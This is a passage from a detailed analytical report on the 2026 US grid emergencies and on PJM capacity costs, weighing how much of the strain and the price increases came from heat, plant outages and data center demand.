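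The ruling covers only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, so it hasn't closed Campbell. In October the Department asked the full court to rehear the case, as Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026) reported. A group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the judges had limited the Department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The request still appears to be pending in early December.

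Wright issued the seventh order anyway. Environmental groups responded that they were "evaluating all legal options" (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Opponents have also challenged the later Campbell orders and orders for other plants.

If the ruling stands, most of these orders look vulnerable, because Wright defends the renewals with the same long-term forecasts. For the later orders, the Department can also cite more recent events, such as the EEA 2 that MISO declared in its North and Central regions on January 24, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern. But a January emergency that lasts a day or two justifies a short order that month better than one that runs until mid-May.

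The ruling also doesn't settle whether Consumers can collect the $42 million it spent under an order that has since been struck down. Consumers joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs. A separate lawsuit over FERC's decision to spread those costs across the Midwest is on hold until the courts resolve the challenges to the orders themselves.

### Did the grid need these plants in July?

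The Department of Energy's public statements don't show how much Campbell produced in July. *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest* (2026), the Department's August announcement, describes the plant as "operating regularly during periods of high energy demand". But the Department had used the same words in February, according to the American Public Power Association, so they are poor evidence about July. Wright's August order doesn't mention the July 15 emergency, although MISO must report to the Department daily on whether Campbell is complying.

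Campbell probably ran that evening. Evening power prices in MISO that week were far above a coal plant's fuel costs, so MISO would have used Campbell's power unless the plant had broken down.

At full power, the plant would have met about 1.3% of MISO's net load. Without it, MISO would have needed up to 1.4 GW from elsewhere while already importing more than ever before. MISO could probably have found that much. Even if only 45% of its 9 GW of emergency-only resources had responded, as in June 2025, they would have provided about 4 GW. However, MISO may already have been using some of those resources on July 15.

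Losing Schahfer and Culley as well would have raised the gap to about 2.4 GW and made blackouts more likely. MISO hasn't published the reserve figures needed to estimate how likely they would have been.

MISO doesn't count Campbell in its capacity planning, so the region should have had enough capacity without the plant. The region still had an EEA 2 on July 15, even though Campbell was probably running. This gives some support to Wright's view that Midwest supply is tighter than the planning figures suggest.

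The same uncertainty applies to Wright's claim in November that keeping plants like Campbell open "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The Department's main evidence is that Campbell ran at more than 650 MW every day before and during Winter Storm Fern. That would have prevented a blackout only if MISO had too little other power to replace the plant's output. At EEA 2, MISO still had its minimum reserves.

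Campbell could still be worth its cost as insurance. ERCOT's price limit of $5,000 per megawatt-hour is one rough measure of what power is worth during a shortage. At that value, Campbell would have had to prevent about 52,000 megawatt-hours of blackouts in 404 days, or about 36 hours of its full output, to justify its $259 million net cost. MISO's EEA 2 on July 15 lasted about four hours, and nobody lost power for lack of supply. But a blackout in dangerous heat could cost far more than $5,000 per megawatt-hour. At $50,000, preventing blackouts equal to less than four hours of the plant's full output would have justified the cost.

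The two Eddystone units presumably ran on July 2 if they were working, since PJM used every available generator. Without them, the region would still have had more than 5,700 MW of reserves above its requirement in the hottest hours, based on an estimate by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association.

A retained plant was most likely to matter in SPP's small western area, where Craig Unit 1 can meet 4% to 7% of demand. It is unknown whether the unit ran on July 20, the day of SPP's EEA 3. If it did, SPP might well have needed rolling blackouts without it. If it didn't, the federal order did not help Colorado on the most dangerous afternoon of the summer.

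## What the summer and the capacity market cost customers

Keeping the Campbell coal plant open cost $259 million in 13 months, which is small next to what customers spend in PJM's ordinary markets. Wholesale power there cost about $10.4 billion in July 2026 alone, compared with $7.95 billion in July 2025. (The 2026 figure is the difference between the seven-month total that Utility Dive reported and the six-month total in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics is the independent monitor of PJM's markets.)

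News reports often merge the two main costs in that total, energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, and its price changes through the day and can jump in a heat wave. Capacity payments go to power plants and demand response providers for promising to be available at peak times. PJM had set the capacity price for July 2026 a year earlier, so the heat couldn't change it.

Customers used about as much electricity as in July 2025, but each megawatt-hour cost roughly $125, up from $96. A higher capacity price explains only about $4 of that increase, and most of the rest probably came from higher energy prices.

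### Energy prices in the heat

The day-ahead price at PJM's western trading hub averaged $479.27 per megawatt-hour over the on-peak hours of July 2, the highest on record for a summer day, according to Micek. PJM's real-time on-peak price had averaged $81.82 in June. If demand averaged 145,000 MW over the 16 on-peak hours that day, the power was worth about $1.1 billion at the hub price, roughly a tenth of PJM's wholesale cost for the whole month.

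Prices also jumped farther west, in MISO and the northern part of SPP, but stayed low in Texas.

Most households don't pay for such a spike right away, because their utility or supplier sets their rate for months at a time. The company buys much of its power in advance or generates it in its own plants, so it pays the spot price for only part of what it sells. It usually recovers any extra cost through later rates. If a home used 40 kilowatt-hours during the on-peak hours of July 2, that power cost about $19 at the hub price, compared with about $3 at June's average. Even if the company had bought all of it at the hub price, recovering the extra $16 over a year would add only about $1.30 a month to the home's bill. But customers whose rates follow the wholesale price pay for a spike on their next bill.

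The winter cost PJM's customers more than the July heat did. Wholesale power cost $15.2 billion in January 2026, or $191 per megawatt-hour. The price at the western hub reached an all-time high of $890.01 that month during a winter storm.

### How one auction sets the price for everyone

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future June-through-May year and adds a reserve. It then holds an auction to buy that much capacity. It credits each plant with less than its full output, based on how much the plant is likely to produce when the grid is most strained. Roughly, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, then pays every accepted plant the price at which supply meets demand. The price can be higher in an area if power lines can't carry enough electricity into it.

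A small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys. Suppose plants offer 100,000 MW of capacity for $150 per megawatt per day or less, and the next 10,000 MW for $300. Data centers then add 5,000 MW to the amount the grid needs.

| | Before the data centers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100,000 MW | 105,000 MW |
| Price per megawatt per day | $150 | $300 |
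| Yearly cost to other customers | $5.48 billion | $10.95 billion |
| Yearly cost to the data centers | None | $0.55 billion |

The data centers pay the full price for their own capacity, but other customers still pay almost $5.5 billion more than before for the same capacity.

PJM normally holds its capacity auction three years ahead, but it has recently been running late and held the auction for June 2026 through May 2027 in July 2025. The price was $329.17 per megawatt per day, up from $28.92 for the same period two years earlier. At that price, the 5,530 MW of demand response that PJM accepted costs customers about $660 million for the year. PJM called on this pool of demand response customers to get through July 2.

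### The auction of July 2026

On July 14, as the second heat wave was starting, PJM announced the result of its auction for June 2028 through May 2029. The price was $325, the maximum allowed, and the accepted capacity was worth $16.4 billion. PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) compares recent years:

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | PJM's estimate without a cap | Value of accepted capacity | Reserve margin | Target margin |
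|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

(These are the prices for most of the region. Some areas paid more in 2024 and 2025.)

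The target is the level of reserves at which PJM would expect to run short of power on one day in ten years. Missing it in 2028 would raise the risk of blackouts. PJM still had slightly more reserves than its target in the summer of 2026, but it needed emergency measures on July 2.

PJM, FERC and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed on the price cap and a matching floor, the American Public Power Association reported. The limits cover four auctions. When PJM simulated the July auction without them, the cost was $13.3 billion higher, at $29.7 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more capacity. The cap therefore saved customers a great deal of money in the short run, with almost no loss of supply.

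The long-run effect may be different, because the simulation used the offers that owners had actually made, and PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), companies also hesitate to build because they don't know how much data center demand will materialize and because PJM keeps considering major changes to the market.

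High prices haven't yet brought much new supply. Only about 525 MW of the capacity PJM accepted in July came from new plants and upgrades. The total rose by 3,733 MW, mainly because PJM gave existing plants more credit and fewer owners held back their capacity. A year earlier, PJM (2025) had counted more than 46,000 MW of approved projects that developers hadn't built, and attributed many of the delays to permits, supply chains and changing project costs.

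### From a capacity price to a monthly bill

A home's share of the capacity cost depends mainly on how much power it uses when the whole grid is near its peak. Suppose a home's supplier has to buy 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) of capacity to serve it. At $329.17 per megawatt per day, that costs about 99 cents a day, or $30 a month. The same capacity cost $2.64 a month at the 2024 price and $24.63 at the 2025 price. Most of the increase came in June 2025, and June 2026 added about $5 a month.

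Spreading the cost over all electricity use gives a lower figure. Monitoring Analytics put it at $20.33 per megawatt-hour for June 2026, or about $18 for a home that used 900 kilowatt-hours that month. But this average includes factories and data centers, whose demand is steadier. The cost for a home that runs its air conditioner on the hottest afternoons is probably more than $18.

Not every household pays the full amount. A utility that owns enough plants to serve its customers earns the capacity price as a seller and pays it as a buyer, so the two largely cancel out. For a similar reason, PJM cautions that the $16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that capacity price increases pass directly to consumers in some states but not in others.

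Capacity wasn't the largest cause of higher wholesale costs in the first half of 2026. Monitoring Analytics compared those months with the same period of 2025, when the old $28.92 price still applied until June:

| Cost per megawatt-hour in PJM | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
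| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Energy accounts for 61% of the increase and capacity for 34%. January accounted for a third of the half-year's cost. Gas plants often set the energy price, so expensive gas during the cold weather was probably an important cause.

If a supplier passed on the whole increase, a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $35 more. Its bill also covers local lines, storm repairs and state programs, which aren't part of these wholesale costs. Utilities often recover storm costs over several years, so customers may still be paying for damage from July's thunderstorms long after 2026.

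Household power bills in the PJM area rose by about 20%, according to *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry.

### How much of the capacity cost is due to data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning the auction with both existing and forecast data centers removed from PJM's demand forecast. It then subtracts what the remaining customers would have paid from the actual cost. For the July 2026 auction, the difference was $6.3 billion, or 38.2% of the total. Over the last four auctions, it was $29.4 billion, or 46%.

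Without data centers, the July auction would therefore have cost about $10.1 billion. The price would have been roughly $200 to $220 per megawatt per day instead of $325, depending on how much less capacity PJM bought.

The share of the cost attributed to data centers fell from about 49% in the three earlier auctions combined to 38% in July, even though their forecast demand rose from 7,927 MW in the first of the four auctions to 21,470 MW in the latest. The share fell because the cap kept the actual cost from rising much, while the estimated cost without data centers went up. If that estimate stayed at $10.1 billion, data centers would account for about two-thirds of the $29.7 billion cost that PJM simulated without a cap.

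For the first half of 2026, Monitoring Analytics estimated the effect at $11.11 per megawatt-hour, or 9.7% of the total wholesale cost. For a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $10 a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, which this estimate does not include.

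### Objections to the estimate

Removing any other 21,000 MW of demand would have lowered the price just as much. In the hypothetical auction above, the last 5,000 MW raises the total cost by $6 billion whether it comes from data centers, electric heating or new factories. Building more plants or keeping old ones open would also have lowered the price. Coal offers in the July auction fell by 3,541 MW, mostly because of planned closures. The monitor's figure is a good estimate of what customers would save without data centers, but addressing other causes could save some of the same money, so the separate estimates could add up to more than the whole bill.

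Still, there is good reason to single out data centers. PJM attributed the growth in its forecast between the last two auctions mainly to large loads. Its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the earlier shortfall to "an unprecedented surge in data center load" combined with supply chain problems.

In October, data centers' actual demand was about half of what PJM forecast for 2028. Since the auction, utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. As a result, the capacity PJM still needs to buy could fall from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

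Without the doubtful forecasts, the shortfall would have been about nine-tenths smaller, but the July price might still have been $325. PJM would still have needed about 138,900 MW from the auction, and owners had offered only 139,600 MW, some of it at prices above the cap.

Boswall and colleagues put most of the blame on PJM itself. They spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells energy data to clients and follows an industry that benefits if the blame falls elsewhere, but PJM's rules clearly do matter. Between the auctions for 2024 and 2025, generators offered about 18,600 MW more installed capacity, mostly because Dominion's territory rejoined the auction. Yet the capacity PJM credited to them fell by about 9,200 MW, largely because PJM had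 changed how it rates plants. (PJM also changed how it calculates the amount it needs, so this drop doesn't translate directly into a higher price.)

Both explanations can be right. Monitoring Analytics estimated the price without the data centers under PJM's existing rules. Boswall and colleagues included the data centers but corrected what they see as errors in the rules. Either change can lower the price a lot when supply is tight, but the two estimates can't be added together.

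The industry's other defense is that data centers help pay for the grid. A large customer that uses power around the clock can spread the fixed cost of power lines over more sales, which lowers rates for everyone if the customer pays more than it costs to connect and serve. Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of serving data centers with the revenue they bring in in *Beyond the Headlines*, a study that CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for and reviewed before publication. The industry's argument may hold for power lines in some places, but it doesn't answer the monitor's point about capacity, because a data center can cover all its own costs and still raise the capacity price that its neighbors pay.

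### Pledges and special rates

On March 4, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs. Bowring argues that they can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. To keep it in the hypothetical auction, data centers would have to pay other customers about $5.5 billion a year on top of their own $0.55 billion bill, and PJM has no mechanism for such payments.

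Bowring wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction. They would sign contracts for their own power plants, and PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that couldn't. Other customers would then pay a price that didn't depend on data center demand. In March, the PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, similarly asked for large new data centers to be kept out of the main auction until they bring their own capacity.

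This works only if it adds supply that would not otherwise exist. If a data center signed a contract with an existing plant, that plant would no longer be available to other customers, and the price in the main auction could still rise.

Utilities and state regulators can also set special rates for large loads. In *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads*, a Regulatory Assistance Project guide, Eberle and Kadoch (2026) argue that regulators designed their usual practices for slower and more predictable growth. Special rates typically require a data center to sign a long contract, provide financial security and pay a minimum charge even if it uses less power than it requested. Without these terms, a utility might build a substation for a 300 MW data center that ends up using 100 MW, and leave other customers to pay for the unused part. A state can't use special rates to change PJM's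 capacity price, however.

The cost of larger transmission projects is a separate dispute. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order requiring PJM to justify its rules for large loads didn't address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

### PJM's extra purchase of new supply

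PJM's response to the shortfall is a one-time purchase of new capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. Under the original plan, PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, the American Public Power Association reported. That limit is almost exactly the price in PJM's simulation without a price cap. PJM would buy less if data centers and others signed their own contracts for new plants.

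Buying all 6,831 MW at the maximum price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years. Buying Jefferies' figure of 630 MW at that price would cost about $128 million a year. Because the contracts are so long, overestimating data center demand could be expensive, since someone would have to pay for the extra plants even if the data centers never opened.

PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30, but on September 29 FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. PJM postponed the purchase, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

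On October 29 PJM filed a revised reliability backstop proposal with a target start date of March 1, 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). The revision changed the financial requirements for the companies that supply customers with power and the method for dividing the cost. PJM still intends large loads to pay for the new capacity. If they do, other customers won't fund these contracts but will still pay the higher price that data centers cause in the main auction.

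### The dispute over the next auction

PJM plans to open its next auction, which covers June 2029 through May 2030, on December 9. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that Monitoring Analytics and state consumer advocates have asked PJM to wait until it can remove doubtful data centers from its forecast. They warn that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability. PJM is already introducing stricter checks on large-load forecasts, but it usually finishes its new forecast in February, as the Maryland Office of People's Counsel noted in August in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026).

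*PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026) reports that advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC on November 27 to order a delay, and that FERC had not ruled by early December. The price must be between $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt per day. If PJM bought about as much capacity as it did in July, customers would pay about $7.9 billion less at the lowest price than at the highest. The monthly cost for the home that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity would be about $17 instead of $31.

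The actual saving would probably be smaller, since a better forecast might lower the price only partway or not at all. Waiting would also give companies less time to build plants before June 2029. But the July auction brought in so little new capacity that a delay of a few months would probably make little difference to supply. Buying capacity for data centers that never open could cost customers much more than the delay would.

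## How much of the strain came from data centers

Monitoring Analytics can estimate how much data centers add to the capacity bill by rerunning an auction without them, but nobody can use that method to estimate how much they strained the grid on the afternoon of July 2. Bloomberg and many other outlets attributed the summer's emergencies to extreme heat combined with record data center demand. Wittenberg and Storrow (2026) gave that explanation in *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* the day before PJM's record.

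The claim that data centers strained the grid is largely right for PJM, especially in Northern Virginia, though heat added far more to the July 2 peak than a year of data center growth did. Little evidence supports the claim in MISO or SPP. Texas also has many new data centers, and it broke its demand record by a wide margin without any emergency.

### How much power data centers were using

Most published figures for data center demand are forecasts or requests for service. Metered figures are rare because grid operators depend on local utilities to report what individual customers use.

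The best metered figure for PJM is from the July 2025 peak, when large loads, presumably almost all data centers, drew 8,167 MW (PJM, 2026). Dominion's territory accounted for 5,563 MW, American Electric Power's for 1,726 MW, the Chicago area for 623 MW and part of New Jersey for 255 MW. PJM had no usable records for its other areas, so the true total was higher. It had forecast 7,735 MW from large loads at that peak, which was too low even though the forecast covered more areas.

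Only broader estimates are available for 2026. Monitoring Analytics found 11,993 MW of data center demand in the forecast used for the June 2026 to May 2027 capacity auction. In October, PJM estimated about 11,000 MW. If both are right, data centers connected a little more slowly than PJM had expected. Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) described slower connections in several regions, where grid operators had lowered their summer forecasts.

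An increase from 8,167 MW in July 2025 to 11,000 MW in October 2026 is growth of about 2.3 GW a year. This rate may be too high, since the later figure probably covers more areas.

Data centers accounted for 6.5% of demand across PJM on July 2, but a much larger share in Virginia. Demand in Dominion's territory rose by 1,784 MW, or 7%, that afternoon, which implies a peak of roughly 27 GW. Even at their 2025 level of demand, data centers would have accounted for about 20% of that peak. PJM expected Dominion to have 61.6% of the region's data center demand in 2026, which would mean its data centers used about 6.8 GW, or 25% of the peak.

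In Texas, ERCOT observed 4,370 MW of large loads in July, less than half of the 9,456 MW it had approved to start drawing power. That is 4.8% of the July 22 demand record, but the share at the peak was probably lower, because ERCOT adds up each site's highest reading of the month, and sites don't all peak at once. The figure also includes factories and cryptocurrency mines. Yes Energy, a company that sells grid data, counts more than 3 GW of mines in Texas that respond to prices. If most of those are in ERCOT's figure, ordinary data centers account for perhaps 1 to 1.5 GW. The figure may also leave out older data centers that never went through ERCOT's approval process.

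Texas utilities reported 7,401 MW of requested data center demand for 2026, according to 660 AM The Answer's *ERCOT reports highlight energy demands on state grid*. That is 3 GW more than ERCOT observed from all large loads combined.

There doesn't appear to be a metered total of data center demand for the whole country. PJM and Texas together had roughly 15 GW, including the Texas cryptocurrency mines. *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid’s data center challenges* (Storrow, 2026) describes data centers as a small but growing part of demand in SPP. MISO doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure.

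### The same heat, a year apart

One way to separate growth from weather is to compare days that were equally hot. Dajewski gave PJM's members a table of hot days since 2012, with the average temperature across the region and an index that combines heat and humidity. These are some of them:

| Day | Average temperature | Heat-humidity index | Peak demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2013 | 93°F | 83 | 157.5 |
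| July 25, 2016 | 93°F | 83 | 150.2 |
| July 16, 2024 | 93°F | 83 | 152.6 |
| June 23, 2025 | 95°F | 84 | 160.2 |
| July 1, 2026 | 95°F | 84 | 161.6 |
| July 2, 2026 | 97°F | 85 | 168.3 |
| July 3, 2026 (holiday) | 95°F | 84 | 159.4 |

June 23, 2025 and July 1, 2026 were equally hot and humid, but demand was 1.4 GW higher in 2026. The next day was 2°F hotter, and demand rose another 6.7 GW to a record. Data centers can't grow noticeably in a day, so nearly all of that increase came from the weather. Of the total 8.1 GW increase since June 23, 2025, about 17% seems to have come from a year's growth and 83% from heat.

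The growth estimate is very uncertain, though. July 3 was as hot and humid as July 1, but demand was 2.2 GW lower, probably because many businesses had closed for the holiday. That difference between two equally hot days in the same week was larger than the apparent growth over a year. Hot nights also raise demand the next day, and buildings were already warm on July 2 from the previous day and night.

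Demand response makes the comparison harder. It reduced demand on June 23, 2025, according to PJM's summer outlook (2026), but PJM didn't use it on July 1, 2026. Dajewski's figure for July 2 adds back the cuts customers made, but it is unclear whether the June 23 figure does. Energy GPS's *PJM's Summer Search* (2026) lists the same figure, 160.2 GW, as the metered peak for 2025, which suggests that it leaves the cuts out. If so, and if customers cut more than 1.4 GW that day, demand at the same temperature fell over the following year. PJM has also published a preliminary figure of 161.3 GW for June 23, which would reduce the growth to 0.3 GW.

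Other changes hide growth in data center demand. Rooftop solar panels reduce what the grid has to supply, and new air conditioners and lights use less power than the ones they replace. Among the three days at 93°F, demand was 4.9 GW lower in 2024 than in 2013, although data centers almost certainly added several gigawatts. Demand from everything else must have fallen by more than 5 GW, unless the 2013 day was unusual in some way that the averages miss. The 1.4 GW increase from 2025 to 2026 could likewise be about 2.3 GW of data center growth minus a 0.9 GW drop in other demand.

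The effect of data centers is easier to see in demand at night, when air conditioners and factories use less power. Monitoring Analytics found that PJM's average demand from January to late July 2026 was 2,281 MW higher in off-peak hours and 1,721 MW higher in on-peak hours than in the same months of 2025. Data center growth, partly offset by rooftop solar during the day, would produce this pattern, but so would a colder winter, because electric heating runs at night.

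PJM's July demand record came from a few extremely hot days, whereas steady growth in data centers raises demand in every hour. Over the whole month, PJM's customers used 81,942 gigawatt-hours, 1.3% less than in July 2025, even though data centers were using more.

Energy GPS reached a stronger conclusion by plotting PJM's evening demand against the temperature in Philadelphia. It found that demand at a given temperature had risen from year to year, "in no small part" because of data centers. The direction is probably right, but Philadelphia's temperature is a poor guide to the weather across a region that reaches Chicago. The firm also noted that PJM's metered summer peak grew from 147.8 GW in 2022 to 162.2 GW in 2026. That 14.4 GW increase is more than all of PJM's data centers use, so weather or other kinds of growth must account for part of it.

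### What would have prevented the shortage on July 2?

A year's growth is only part of what data centers added to the strain, because PJM had to serve the older ones too. After plant outages, PJM's summer capacity fell about 6.3 GW short of what customers would have used on July 2 without demand response. The table changes one condition at a time:

| Change to July 2 | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
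| None | | 6.3 GW short |
| The weather of July 1 | 6.7 GW less demand | About even |
| A typical level of plant outages | 5.6 GW more supply | 0.7 GW short |
| Data centers at their July 2025 level | About 2.3 GW less demand | 4 GW short |
| No data centers | About 11 GW less demand | 4.7 GW to spare |

(The calculation leaves out imports, operating reserves, and wind and solar output beyond what PJM counts on. It also assumes that PJM would have had the same power plants without data centers.)

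Slightly milder weather, a normal level of outages or the absence of data centers would each have removed most or all of the 6.3 GW shortfall. Their effects add up to far more than that, so there is no single correct way to divide the shortfall among the three causes.

Heat caused the unexpected part of the strain. PJM's normal and extreme forecasts for summer demand both included the data centers it expected, and differed mainly in the weather they assumed. ReliabilityFirst (2026) pointed out that demand on July 2 came close to the extreme forecast. PJM had enough power for its data centers in ordinary summer heat, but not enough to serve them with a comfortable margin in extreme heat with so many plants out of service.

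The evidence that data centers strained the grid is stronger in Northern Virginia, where they use a large share of the power and the lines bringing it in were full. Grid Status looked at prices at a substation on the site of a Digital Realty data center there. During the heat wave, congestion on the lines often raised the daytime price at the substation more than $500 per megawatt-hour above the price in the rest of Dominion's territory, and the evening gap regularly exceeded $1,000.

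These lines were also under strain outside the big heat waves. On May 26, nearly a week after the May heat ended, power flows exceeded PJM's limits on 230-kilovolt lines in Data Center Alley for several hours, according to Monitoring Analytics. PJM often sets the limits in its market software about 5% below a line's rating, so the lines may not have been physically overloaded. But such flows are expected when a large, constant load outgrows the local network.

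### Causes on the other grids

| | Heat | Power supply | Transmission lines | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, July 2 | Record average temperature | Outages far above normal | Full into Maryland and Virginia | About 11 GW |
| MISO, July 15 | Above normal | Plant failures, weak wind | Role unclear | Unknown |
| SPP West, July 20 | Widespread | Plant failures, weak wind and solar | Limited links to SPP's East | Unknown |
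| ERCOT, July 22 | Well above normal | Weak wind, but ample solar, gas and batteries | Little effect on prices | Under 4.4 GW, including mines |

Plant failures are the best explanation for the emergencies in MISO and SPP. Grid Status traced the trouble in MISO on July 15 to breakdowns at coal and gas plants on a day when forecasts already called for little wind. High demand alone is a weak explanation, because E&E News reported that MISO had served 121 GW on June 30, about 1 GW more than on July 15. MISO's demand record of 127 GW dates from 2011, long before the current rush to build data centers.

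Demand in Texas grew quickly, but large loads account for only part of the growth. The July 2026 peak was 9.4 GW higher than the July 2025 peak. Even if all the large load that ERCOT observed had been new that year, it would account for less than half of the increase. That load was already 4,049 MW in January and was slightly lower in June, at 3,966 MW (ERCOT, 2026).

Weather explains some of the rest, but Grid Status found that several parts of Texas use more power at a given temperature than they did a year earlier. In the South Central region, which includes Austin and San Antonio, the increase was several thousand megawatts. An analyst quoted by S&P Global pointed to population growth and the oil fields of the Permian Basin as well as data centers.

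The clearest effect of a single data center was in ERCOT's small West region, where OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene had begun to draw power. This is probably the site that FactSet (2026) described as the largest new load in Texas that year, at about 400 MW, a third of its planned 1.2 GW. That much extra demand is easy to see in a region with few large cities, but it is less than half a percent of Texas's record demand.

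Texas has also added far more capacity since 2022, about 60 GW compared with 22 GW in PJM, according to FactSet. Those additions equal 66% of record demand in Texas but only 13% in PJM. The comparison somewhat overstates Texas's advantage, since much of its new capacity is solar, which produces nothing after dark. Still, slow construction explains PJM's trouble better than data centers alone do, because Texas also connected large new loads and had spare power.

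Plant closures probably mattered less on the worst days, partly because federal orders had kept six plants open. Most of the plants unavailable on July 2, 15 and 20 had broken down, though earlier closures had left these grids with less spare capacity.

### What data centers did on the hot days

There is little sign that PJM's data centers cut their demand. FactSet (2026) wrote in July that PJM got through the peak partly by "asking data centers to self-supply", but PJM never used its authority over the data centers' generators. FactSet may have mistaken the July 2 warning for an order.

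PJM may have paid some data centers to cut back. Baker broke down the demand response by notice time and area but not by type of customer, so data centers' contribution is unknown. PJM's emergency class, for customers with their own generators, probably came to only about 200 MW. If all of those customers had been data centers, they would have taken less than 2% of PJM's data center demand off the grid.

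Factories in American Electric Power's territory seem to have cut back on July 2 to avoid peak charges, but Grid Status saw no similar drop in demand in other parts of PJM with many data centers. A data center has less to gain from shutting down for an afternoon than a factory that can make up the lost production later, and its customers expect it to keep running.

Data centers could have taken a lot of demand off the grid by running on diesel generators if PJM had needed it. Wittenberg and Storrow reported that Virginia has permitted more than 8,000 of these generators at data centers in recent years. A third of the state's data centers are within 500 feet of residential areas or schools, and some neighbors had worried about diesel fumes.

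Texas data centers have cut their power use in an emergency at least once. ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said some data centers and crypto mines did so voluntarily during the January winter storm, according to Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). There was no shortage for them to respond to on July 22.

Large loads can also cause trouble by suddenly cutting their power use. In the first seven months of 2026, ERCOT counted eight "ride-through events," in which a brief disturbance causes a large customer's equipment to drop off the grid. Two of them were in July.

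### How bitcoin mines respond to prices

Bitcoin mining is unusually flexible because a mine can switch off its computers within minutes and lose only the bitcoin it would have earned. Operators decide whether to run the computers based on the price of power and on "hashprice", the expected revenue from a given amount of computing power.

For example, suppose a machine uses 30 watts for each terahash per second of mining speed, or 0.72 kilowatt-hours a day. If each terahash per second earns 15 cents a day, the machine makes money as long as power costs less than about $208 per megawatt-hour. If mining revenue falls by half, the limit falls to $104. A mine with machines of different ages will shut them down in stages as the power price rises, starting with the least efficient.

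*Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) analyzed hourly data from three Texas zones in 2021 and 2022. It found that mines ran near full power when electricity was cheap and began to cut back above a certain price. When mining revenue was low, a 10% rise in the power price reduced their demand by about 5%. The reduction was about 3% at a typical revenue level and close to zero when revenue was high.

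Mines also cut their demand in response to the transmission charges that Texas bases on each summer month's peak. Between noon and 7 pm from June to September, their demand was about 9% lower than expected in 2021 and 39% lower in 2022. Majumder found that it fell as the grid approached a likely monthly peak, even after accounting for the price of power. Majumder found no such response on summer nights or outside the summer, when there was no charge to avoid.

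On July 22, 2026, power cost less than $30 per megawatt-hour at the peak, so the mines' main reason to stop was the transmission charge. If 3 GW of mines had cut their use by 39%, they would have lowered the record by about 1.2 GW, or 1.3%. They may have cut more, because mining revenue was low in 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026). But the Texas market has changed a lot since 2022, and Majumder warns against treating mines as a fixed resource. If the price of bitcoin jumped, they might be less likely to shut down when the grid needs it.

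The transmission charge also rewards cuts at the wrong time. Consultants at Charles River Associates concluded that it drives most demand response in Texas, but that the hours it targets don't match those of highest net load, according to ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026). They also raised concerns about the many crypto mines in ERCOT's Emergency Response Service, which pays customers to be ready to cut their use in an emergency. Prices are usually high by the time ERCOT declares an emergency, so a mine in the program may already have shut down, leaving nothing to cut.

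### Who blames what

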